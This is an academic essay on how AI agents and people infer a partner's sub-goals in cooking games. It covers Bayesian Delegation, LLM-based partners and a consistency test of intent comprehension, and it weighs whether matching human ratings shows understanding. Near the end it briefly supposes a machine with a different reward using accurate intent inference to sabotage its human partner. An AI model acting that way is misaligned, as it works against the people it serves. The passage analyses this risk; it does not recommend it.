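| Same prior, no updating | 37.6 ± 1.6 | 41.3 ± 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Equal prior, with updating | 50.4 ± 2.0 | 56.8 ± 2.1 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| No shared sub-goals | 71.6 ± 2.4 | 67.2 ± 2.3 | 13.1 | 4.9 |
| Greedy | 71.1 ± 2.4 | 75.9 ± 2.3 | 17.2 | 12.0 |

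The last two models do badly partly because their cooks can't plan to work on a sub-goal together. In the divided kitchen, neither cook can make the dish alone, so these teams often fail.

The first two rows differ only in whether the cooks learn from each other's actions, so comparing them shows what updating adds. With two cooks, updating saves 2.3 steps. The standard error of this difference is the square root of 1.4² + 1.6², or about 2.1, so the saving could easily be chance. With three cooks, updating saves 6.8 steps with a standard error of 2.8, a difference that would arise by chance only about one time in 70. The results are too uncertain to tell whether updating becomes more useful as the team grows, because the two savings differ by 4.5 steps with a standard error of 3.5.

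The good prior matters much more. Replacing it with equal probabilities adds 15 steps with two cooks and 22 with three, which are about six and eight times their standard errors.

These calculations may understate how reliable the benefit of updating is. Some kitchens and recipes take much longer than others, which increases the standard errors even though every model ran on the same nine combinations. Comparing the models within each combination would remove this variation. The shuffles already show a clearer benefit for two cooks, where updating reduces them from 2.6 to 1.0, but they show no such benefit for three.

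The averages also don't show that updating is more useful in some settings than in others. All five models perform similarly with the *Tomato* recipe in the open kitchen. *Salad* in the divided kitchen is much harder, because the cooks need each other's help and have to choose the same order from the recipe's three possible ones. Cooks that never update can agree on an order only by luck.

### Unfamiliar partners

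Wang and colleagues also paired each model with a cook that used a different model. Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps with these partners, compared with 48.8 for the model with an equal prior and 50.0 for the model that never updates its beliefs. Each average has a standard error of about 0.8. Bayesian Delegation's leads of 0.6 and 1.8 steps are about 0.5 and 1.6 times their standard errors, so neither is clear evidence that it is a better partner.

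These averages aren't quite comparable either, because each model's average leaves out games in which it was paired with a copy of itself. Games with Bayesian Delegation as the partner therefore count toward the average of the model that never updates, but not toward Bayesian Delegation's own. If we use only the three partners that both models had, Bayesian Delegation's lead over the model that never updates grows to 2.4 steps, almost twice its standard error. Its lead over the model with an equal prior, calculated the same way, is still only 0.8 steps.

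The equal-prior model improves most with a better-informed partner. Two cooks that both start from equal probabilities take about 50 steps, but pairing one such cook with a cook that has the good prior and never updates reduces this to 38. The equal-prior cook can watch its partner and adapt, so updating can make up for its poor prior as long as its partner has a good one.

None of these figures measures how often the inferences were correct, though the simulation contained the information needed to calculate this. Even that measure would be hard to interpret when all the cooks use Bayesian Delegation, because each takes the job it thinks the team has given it. Two cooks who reach the same allocation are automatically right about each other. A greedy partner would be a better test, since it chooses its sub-goal without considering anyone else.

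Ghose and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation's inferences with a known goal in their study of robots that prompt people to reveal what they are making. But they had to change the method considerably. The robot and the person took turns and couldn't share a sub-task, and the robot had to infer the whole meal. The adapted method's poor result is therefore weak evidence about how well the original infers sub-goals.

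### Recent cooking studies

Newer programs for *Overcooked*-style games often infer what their partner is doing, but researchers usually judge them by the team's score.

*DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with two parts. A large language model, GPT-4o, reads a record of the partner's behaviour and infers what the partner knows, what style of play they prefer, and what they intend to do now, such as chop a tomato. A smaller, faster model uses these inferences to choose the agent's next task. In the first experiment, a person played a fixed strategy five times on each of three maps. The full agent averaged 121, 101 and 104 points, compared with 44, 23 and 9 for a reduced version that didn't reason about its partner.

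This large difference may not come from inferring sub-goals, because the reduced model seems to lose all of GPT-4o's reasoning, which may help in other ways. Removing only the stage that infers intentions is a more specific test, and it also lowered the scores, especially on one map. In a second experiment, 30 people with their own strategies played with the agents and rated them. The full agent averaged just over 4 out of 5 and the reduced model just over 2. The ratings covered how well the agent seemed to understand its partner, but Li and colleagues didn't check its inferences against what the partners were doing. They could have done so in the first experiment, where they knew the partner's strategy.

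*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Beiwen Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write two sets of if-then rules. One predicts the partner's current task from what they are holding, what they last did and the state of the pots. The other uses this prediction to choose the agent's task. The program plays some games, GPT-4o suggests a change to one rule, and the program keeps the new version if the score is at least as good. Once the rules are finished, the agent no longer needs the language model.

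The program logs whether each prediction was correct, but the study's results are team scores. With programmed partners, the full version averaged 153.6 points over ten settings, compared with 145.1 for a version that made no predictions. A third version used predictions only while GPT-4o was writing the rules and ignored them during play. It averaged 155.0 and beat the full version in six of the ten settings. One soup is worth 20 points, so these averages differ by less than half a soup per game. With 20 volunteers as partners, the full version had the highest average in all five kitchens, which suggests that its predictions were more useful with people.

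GPT-4o also revises the rules more to raise the score than to make predictions correct. Its instructions are not to focus on prediction errors unless they repeatedly cause delays or duplicated work. In one example, the original rules nearly always predicted that a partner with empty hands would fetch an onion. GPT-4o changed the prediction to fetching a dish when soup was ready and the pots were full. The average score rose from 160.0 to 186.7, but two changes to the agent's own behaviour also contributed, so the better prediction may have had little effect.

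*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Patrick Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did measure predictions. Its agent learns by playing with partners of varying skill in many different kitchens. It also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like after the next time step, which requires anticipating its partner's move. In a test with 73 people, it scored higher than five other agents, and people rated it best at adapting to them.

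The researchers compared each predicted position with where the partner actually went. The agent predicted both programmed and human partners' movements well above chance, and its predictions were more accurate for people who performed better. But predicting the next movement isn't the same as inferring the sub-goal, because someone walking down a corridor will probably take another step in the same direction whether they want a tomato or a lettuce. A simple rule that predicts they will keep going could also beat chance.

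The agent's internal state contains information about its partner's skill, and the agent uses this information when choosing what to do. In one scene, the agent is carrying an onion and can add it to a nearby pot that holds one onion or a more distant pot that holds two. With a well-trained partner, it tends to use the nearby pot because the partner is likely to help fill both. With a less skilled partner, it tends to fill the more distant pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. This adaptation is useful, but it doesn't require knowing what the partner is doing at that moment. The researchers conclude that the agent represents its partner's broad skill rather than detailed intentions.

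### Good scores with wrong inferences

A wrong inference does no harm if it leads to the same action as the right one. Suppose a partner is chopping a tomato half the time, chopping an onion 30 per cent of the time and fetching a plate otherwise, and chopping the lettuce is the most useful way to help in every case. An observer who always inferred the onion would be wrong 70 per cent of the time but would always choose the most useful action.

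Agents may also guard against their own mistaken predictions. Beiwen Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o an example in which soup is ready and the partner is holding a dish. The prediction in the example is that the partner will collect the soup, but the agent should pick up a dish too in case the partner doesn't.

Cooking games make this more likely because many joint plans earn similar scores, as Tisnikar and colleagues note of *Overcooked*. If the observer expects one plan and the partner follows another, the team may lose little. The partner can also adjust to the observer, as the worker did in the warehouse. A program that reconsiders at every step may correct its mistake before it affects the result.

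Even when the right inference matters, an average score may not show it. Suppose each cook has to choose between two jobs, and an observer who picks the same job as its partner wastes ten steps. An observer who is right 90 per cent of the time loses an average of one step, and one who is right half the time loses five. If this situation comes up in only one game in ten, their average scores differ by 0.4 steps, about half the standard error of the averages for unfamiliar partners in the kitchen study.

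Even when an observer correctly infers that a greedy partner is fetching a tomato, the team will struggle in the divided kitchen if that partner never plans to pass anything across.

Researchers can test how much the score depends on inference by giving one agent the partner's actual sub-goal and another a random one. If both score equally well, the score can't measure how good the inferences are. If their scores differ widely, as in a kitchen where the wrong choice often wastes ten steps, the position of a program's score between theirs shows how much useful information it has inferred.

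## Whether agreement with human ratings shows an understanding of intent

Wang and colleagues conclude that Bayesian Delegation makes inferences about intent that are similar to those of human observers. They don't claim that the program understands intent, but a reader might reach that conclusion with an argument like this:

1. People's ratings express inferences about what the cooks intend.
2. Those inferences are mostly right.
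3. The model's probabilities match the ratings.
4. The best explanation for the match is that the model represents intent as people do.
5. So the model understands intent.

The correlation between the model and the ratings bears directly only on the third step. The others need evidence of their own.

### What the raters were judging

Participants in the kitchen study judged, from the steps the players had just taken, how likely it was that the players were "working on the following tasks right now". A participant could answer by identifying which task the movements would help to complete, without thinking about the players' minds. Csibra and Gergely attribute this kind of reasoning to infants.

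The answer options also excluded some judgements that depend on a cook's beliefs, because they covered only tasks that could start in the kitchen's current state. Suppose a cook sets off to fetch the last plate, not knowing that the other cook has just used it. An observer who considered the first cook's beliefs would say the cook was trying to plate the tomato. But that task can't start without an empty plate, so it wouldn't be among the options.

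A defender of the argument can reply that people readily see simple moving figures as having intentions. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that adults do this even when told not to. In Schachner and Carey's experiments, participants described Tim's intentions in their own words rather than choosing from a list. Their answers depended on whether Tim was moving himself, and none said he intended the movements when a machine was pushing him.

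The kitchen ratings can therefore reasonably be read as judgements about what the cooks were trying to do. Such judgements are enough to attribute a sub-goal, but intention in Bratman's sense also involves commitment. A rating of 0.9 for chopping the tomato doesn't show whether the participant expects the cook to keep chopping it if the lettuce becomes more urgent.

### Agreement and accuracy

People can agree with one another and still be wrong. Nakahashi and Yamada found that people are biased towards obvious plans, and a model with the same bias will match their ratings and repeat their mistakes. In the kitchen study, the researchers compared the ratings with the model's probabilities, but not with the sub-goals that produced the cooks' movements.

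A model can also match people who are fairly accurate without being accurate itself. Suppose a researcher scores the actual task allocation as 1 and every other option as 0. If people's ratings correlate with these scores at a, and the model correlates with people at b, the model's correlation with the truth could be as low as

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For Bayesian Delegation, b is 0.779. If a is 0.8, the model's minimum correlation with the actual sub-goals is 0.25. If a is 0.6, the minimum is slightly below zero, so the model could be useless as a guide to those sub-goals. It would probably do better, since it uses the same evidence as people and assumes that cooks plan sensibly. But the value of b alone guarantees a positive correlation with the actual sub-goals only if a is above about 0.63.

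Researchers need to know an agent's true intention to measure how accurately people infer it. In 2005, Barrett, Todd and colleagues did a cross-cultural study with known intentions, and described the results in its title as "accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone". Accuracy also depends on how much people have seen. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, participants who saw only the team's actions gave the true gem less than half of the probability midway through, but nearly all of it at the last judgement. People may therefore be mostly right by the end of an action and often wrong near the beginning, when an inference would be most useful to a teammate.

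People can identify an agent's goal but misunderstand its behaviour. In the study by Alanqary and colleagues, participants recognised what an agent wanted but not what kind of mistake it had made.

People couldn't cook together if they usually misread each other, which is a good reason to expect some accuracy from human ratings of intent. But cooks in a real kitchen can also talk, and someone who starts on the wrong vegetable soon finds out. Participants who watched a few steps of a silent animation could not talk to the agents or find out when they had misread them.

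### What a good fit proves

In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argue that a close fit is weak evidence for a theory with adjustable parameters. A reader also needs to know which results the theory couldn't have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and how likely those results were beforehand. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, they add that a fit is meaningful only if the theory could plausibly have failed. They accept Kepler's work as good practice because it was clear what observations would have contradicted it.

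In the corridor example, suppose people think the tomato is 8 times as likely as the lettuce when the cook steps left, and half as likely when the cook steps right. A researcher who can choose both the prior and β can match these judgements exactly, with prior odds of 2 to 1 for the tomato and a β of about 0.7. This is a weak test of the model, because two adjustable numbers were fitted to two judgements. A stronger test is the case where the cook stays still. The fitted model predicts odds of 2 to 1 for the tomato in that case, since staying is equally likely under either sub-goal. If people instead favoured the lettuce by 3 to 1, no choice of prior and β would fit all three judgements.

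Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), argue that researchers too often adjust their models after seeing the data. One of their examples is the illusion that objects move more slowly when they have low contrast with their background. Weiss and colleagues explained this with a prior that most things move slowly. Other researchers then found that fast objects can appear to speed up at low contrast, and defenders of the model noted that a different prior could fit this result too.

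Football goalkeepers are another example. They usually jump before a penalty kick, although they would save more by waiting. Bar-Eli and colleagues proposed that goalkeepers also care about being seen to try. Bowers and Davis don't find this implausible, but they object that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called waiting optimal too.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) distinguish a framework from a model in their reply, *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. The Bayesian framework is a set of tools, so no experiment can refute it, but a particular model makes predictions that can fail. They say that other kinds of model have just as many adjustable parts, and that these parts are easier to see in Bayesian models because researchers have to state the prior and the likelihood. Researchers can also measure a prior independently. For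 the kitchen, they could record how often pairs of people divide the work in each layout and use those frequencies as the prior instead of a formula.

This reply addresses the charge that Bayesian models can't be wrong, but it doesn't show that any particular fit was hard to achieve. Wang and colleagues chose β to fit the ratings and changed the prior between versions, so their correlation is weaker evidence than if they had fixed both in advance. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* raises two related problems about which tasks researchers select and which model they select for each. In the maze experiments by Baker and colleagues, for example, one prior over goals fitted best in the first two tasks and another in the third.

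### A test that inverse planning could have failed

*Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2008) compared inverse planning with simple motion cues. Twenty people from MIT watched a red dot and a green dot move through a maze for four or six steps. They judged whether each dot was approaching or avoiding the other, or answered that they couldn't tell. Three of the mazes had identical dot movements and differed only in where the gaps in the walls were.

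The motion-cue rule classified a dot as approaching when it moved closer to the other dot and as avoiding it when it moved away, so its answers were the same in all three mazes. People's answers changed with the position of the gaps, as inverse planning predicted. When the red dot moved towards the green one despite having an exit behind it, people were confident that it was approaching. Without that exit, they were unsure, since a dot that wanted to escape might also have to go that way.

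This is stronger evidence than a high correlation across easy scenes because the result could have favored the cue rule, and would have if people had given the same answers in all three mazes. A study made up mostly of direct paths, where the two approaches make the same predictions, would provide little evidence about how people infer intent.

Even a demanding test covers a limited range of scenes. In the third maze experiment, the sub-goal model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.97 at its best settings and 0.96 in cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit it. This suggests that the close fit depended little on the choice of settings. But the held-out trials showed only one agent in a simple maze. The six kitchen scenes are also narrow, so they don't show how well Bayesian Delegation would match people's judgements of a cook who had forgotten where the plates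 were.

### Different processes can give the same answers

Many defenders of Bayesian models would agree that a model can match people's answers without reaching them the same way. Griffiths and colleagues explain that most such models describe the problem people are solving and its ideal solution, without directly describing how the mind reaches an answer. They compare this to aerodynamics, which explains what a bird's wing has to achieve without describing its muscles and bones.

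They also describe how an observer could reach similar answers by a different process, recalling past events that resemble the present one and judging by what happened in them. The remembered events serve as a prior and their similarity to the present event serves as a likelihood, but the observer never multiplies the two. In the kitchen, someone who remembered many cooks reaching for tomatoes could approximate Bayesian Delegation without any planning.

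Bowers and Davis use the term "theoretical Bayesian" only for people who think the mind does something close to the actual Bayesian calculation, with stored priors, estimated likelihoods and several competing hypotheses. Griffiths and colleagues doubt that anyone holds this view. They argue that a match between a model and human behaviour matters because it suggests an explanation for the behaviour, which is that it solves the problem people face well. In a rejoinder, Bowers and Davis question whether this adds anything to the claim that people perform nearly optimally. On either view, the match is weak evidence that a model and a person represent intent in the same way.

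The comparison between planning and motion cues illustrates this difficulty. Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum tested two versions of inverse planning. In the simpler one, each dot assumes the other moves at random. In the more complex one, each dot predicts the other's moves from its goal. The two versions attribute very different reasoning to the dots, yet they made similar predictions and both accounted for people's judgements.

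Baker and colleagues also note that their maze results could be explained in two ways. People might apply a theory that agents act rationally, or they might imagine being in the agent's place and use their own ability to plan. Inverse planning is compatible with both. To tell these apart, the researchers propose measuring how observers themselves would plan and testing whether this predicts how they interpret other agents.

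Experiments can narrow the possible explanations for a model's agreement with human ratings. If the model still gives human-like answers after researchers move the walls, change the costs and add new obstacles, it must respond to those features somehow. This supports the conclusion that people and the model are sensitive to the same relationship between goals, situations and actions, but it doesn't show that they compute it in the same way.

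Researchers can tell what Bayesian Delegation represents without the human ratings, because its code stores a probability for every task allocation and calculates how a cook with each sub-task would plan. The ratings are mainly evidence about people, whose reasoning researchers can't read in the same way. It is much harder to tell how a large language model reaches an answer by examining its internal workings, so researchers have to rely more on its behaviour as evidence.

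### Three meanings of understanding

"Understanding intent" can mean predicting what an agent will do, representing the causes of its actions, or using an inference about those causes in new situations. A model may do one of these without the others, and its agreement with human ratings does not guarantee that it does any of them.

A table that stores the participants' average rating for each of the 51 options in the kitchen study has a correlation of 1 with those averages, higher than any planning model is likely to achieve. But the table can't predict a cook's next step, can't judge a seventh scene, and doesn't represent why a cook moves, so it doesn't understand intent in any of the three senses.

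A much larger table would be harder to dismiss. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that people could type in that time. Whatever the other person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. It would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

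A kitchen version of the table would need ratings for every possible history. With 25 pairs of actions at each time step, two cooks have about 95 trillion possible ten-step histories from a single starting layout. If people somehow rated them all and also recorded what they expected next, the table could predict cooks' moves and rate scenes it had not been shown before, without ever inferring what a cook was trying to do.

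Block compares this with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His play looks brilliant until we learn how he does it. Similarly, the judgements in the table would give us good reason to credit the people who filled it in, but not the table.

One objection is that this would attribute every program's intelligence to its programmers. Block answers that programmers could give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, and what it then did with them would be its own achievement. Bayesian Delegation is closer to this case than to the table. Its designers wrote the planner and the prior, but not an answer for each arrangement of tomatoes and plates. *Behaviorism and psychologism* presents a different objection, that Block's machine is disqualified by its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

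Block's argument shows that a system could, in principle, give good answers by looking them up in a table, without representing the causes of action. In practice, nobody could fill in such a table, so a system that performs well across many unfamiliar scenes is very unlikely to be just looking up stored answers.

Block also argues that a different way of thinking can still be intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave as people do and contribute to human journals, but whose minds process information very differently. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent. By the same reasoning, the argument about the kitchen is easier to defend because it requires only that the model represent intent in some adequate way, even if people represent it differently.

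Disagreement with people does not count against a model's understanding of the agent if the model usually finds the actual sub-goal. In the spelling game, for example, exact inference gave some weight to "chump" before most people had thought of the word. A model that was right more often than people in this way would predict the agent better, and its planner would represent the causes of the agent's actions. The disagreement would, however, make the model worse at anticipating what human onlookers think, which a robot needs to do to make its own movements easy for people to interpret.

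Deceptive agents pose the opposite problem. Suppose a cook walks towards the lettuce to make others think that is the goal, then turns back for the tomato. Until the turn, people who suspect nothing rate the lettuce as the more likely goal, and Bayesian Delegation also gives it the higher probability. The ratings and the model may agree perfectly, but both have the wrong sub-goal and neither accounts for the cook's aim to deceive. A model that allowed for deception would match these ratings less closely but infer the cook's intent more accurately.

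### Whether there is more to an intention than a good interpretation

The objections so far assume that there is a fact about what the cook intends, which observers may get right or wrong. Dennett's account of the intentional stance makes this fact more dependent on interpretation. In *True Believers*, he argued that having a belief is just being a system whose behaviour an interpreter can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. If the same is true of intentions, the cook intends to chop the tomato when that intention is part of the interpretation that best predicts what the cook does and would do.

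This brings the ratings closer to the truth but doesn't make them infallible. The most predictive interpretation has to cover the cook's behaviour in many circumstances, including ones that never arise. Participants who see four steps may settle on an interpretation that fails at the fifth. Dennett also held that the patterns that make such predictions work are objective, so an observer who misses one is mistaken, however many others agree.

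On his view, whether the model understands intentions depends largely on how it performs. If supposing that a program understood people's intentions were the best way to predict its behaviour across a wide range of situations, there would be little left to ask about whether it really understood them. The match with the kitchen ratings would be a very small part of the evidence needed to show this.

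A realist holds that an intention is an internal state that helps cause an action, and that two agents could behave alike even if only one had the intention. Block's table supports this view, since it seems to lack something that a person who gave the same answers would have. A more ordinary example is a cook controlled by a program that stores its current sub-task and uses it to choose the next move. The sub-task therefore exists whether or not anyone interprets the cook correctly.

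Dennett could reply that this stored entry counts as a sub-goal only because of the behaviour it produces. If changing it made no difference to what the cook did, nobody would call it a sub-goal. He allowed that internal representations might explain why the intentional stance works so well, but denied that having a belief consists in having them. In *Get Real* (Dennett, 1994), he replied to the philosopher Georges Rey under a heading that named their dispute "Superficialism vs. Hysterical Realism".

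The two views differ most on the complete table, which nobody can build. For real programs they lead to much the same tests, because a realist also needs to see how a supposed inner state affects behaviour when circumstances change. Under either view, agreement with human ratings on six scenes is not enough to show an understanding of intent.

### A test based on consistency

In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) define a language model as understanding a user's intent if its distribution of answers stays the same when the same intent is worded differently, and changes when the intent changes. The test they propose doesn't compare the model's answers with people's.

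To measure this, they divide the variation in a model's answers into three shares that add up to 1:

- Intent sensitivity is the share due to changes in what the user wants.
- Articulation sensitivity is the share due to changes in wording when the intent stays the same.
- Model uncertainty is the share that remains when the model answers exactly the same request several times.

A model that understands intent should have a high first share and a low second share. How large the third share can acceptably be depends on the question, since a request for a random joke should produce varied answers.

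Kunievsky and Evans tested five Llama and Gemma models on questions that required numerical estimates on subjects such as transport, health and personal finance. Each question had 12 versions with different intents and 10 paraphrases. The researchers produced the paraphrases by translating the questions through a series of languages and back into English, then used GPT-4.1 to remove those whose meaning had changed. They put each request to each model 25 times and collected about 1.77 million answers.

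Changes in intent explained about half of the variation in the three larger models' answers, but only about a fifth in the two smaller ones. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. This may seem contradictory, but a model whose answers are mostly random won't respond much to anything. The researchers therefore combine two figures in an overall index. The first is intent sensitivity itself. The second, which they call the meaningful variability share, is

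intent sensitivity / (intent sensitivity + articulation sensitivity)

The index is the harmonic mean of intent sensitivity and the meaningful variability share, so it is high only if both are high. Suppose a small model has an intent sensitivity of 0.2 and an articulation sensitivity of 0.05, while a large model has 0.5 and 0.2. The small model has the better meaningful variability share, 0.80 against 0.71, but its index is only 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the large model. The real results had the same pattern, although the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored only modestly higher than a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

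These models are well behind the strongest ones available in late 2026, so the method has more lasting value than the scores. It detects when a model answers two users differently only because they phrased the same request differently, which a test of average accuracy could miss.

But a program that inferred the lettuce whenever a cook wanted the tomato, and vice versa, would be perfectly consistent and sensitive to intent, yet always wrong. Kunievsky and Evans accept this limitation and present their measure as an addition to accuracy tests. The "intents" in their experiment also differed mainly in details such as the user's income. A program could respond to such details by reading the numbers correctly, without understanding why the user was asking. Block's table would also pass their test if its programmers had filled it in consistently.

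Researchers could still adapt the test for sub-goals. They might show a model a kitchen and a cook's path through it, then mirror both and check that the model's probabilities stay the same. They could then keep the path but move the tomato, and check that the probabilities change when the move makes a different sub-goal more plausible. The three mazes with identical movements already tested sensitivity to the situation in a similar way. Comparing two different routes to the same tomato wouldn't be a fair test of consistency, because one route may reveal the cook's sub-goal sooner and so justify more confidence.

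### Knowing a sub-goal and sharing it

Wang and colleagues suggest that Bayesian Delegation might help align the aims of AI systems with people's and keep those systems from working against human interests. Inferring what people are doing is clearly useful for this, because an assistant meant to help will get in the way if it mistakes the tomato for the lettuce. Many people would also find it tiresome to explain every step.

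Wang and colleagues give all the cooks the same reward function, so each one benefits when the team finishes the dish quickly. A cook infers which job its partner has taken, but the shared reward, not the inference, makes it choose a job that helps. If a person and a machine had different rewards, the machine could make the same inference and use it to pursue its own reward.

Suppose an agent is 93 per cent sure that its partner wants the tomato. Moving the tomato three steps closer would save the partner an expected 2.8 steps or so, and moving it three steps further away would add about the same number. At 50 per cent confidence, both figures would be 1.5. Better inference therefore increases the effect of both help and sabotage. Baker and colleagues model an agent that helps or hinders as taking some function of the other agent's reward as its own. The observed actions do not determine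 the sign of that function.

Two agents can share a sub-goal but have different goals behind it. Two cooks may both want a chopped tomato, one for the team's salad and the other for their own sandwich. They will cooperate until the tomato is ready and then compete for it.

An agent that sincerely adopts a person's sub-goal may still do harm. In the case of the man pumping poisoned water into a house, an observer could correctly infer that his sub-goal is to fill the cistern. A machine that helped him do so would also be helping to poison the household.

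Wang and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They ask which sub-tasks agents should infer, who should decide, and how to represent sub-tasks that fit human values. They also acknowledge that their agents have no way to communicate and resolve a conflict, and say that agents need to make their intentions clear in sensitive uses such as policing, surveillance and warfare. People in these settings often want opposite things, so an agent that correctly inferred everyone's sub-goals would still have to decide whose to support.
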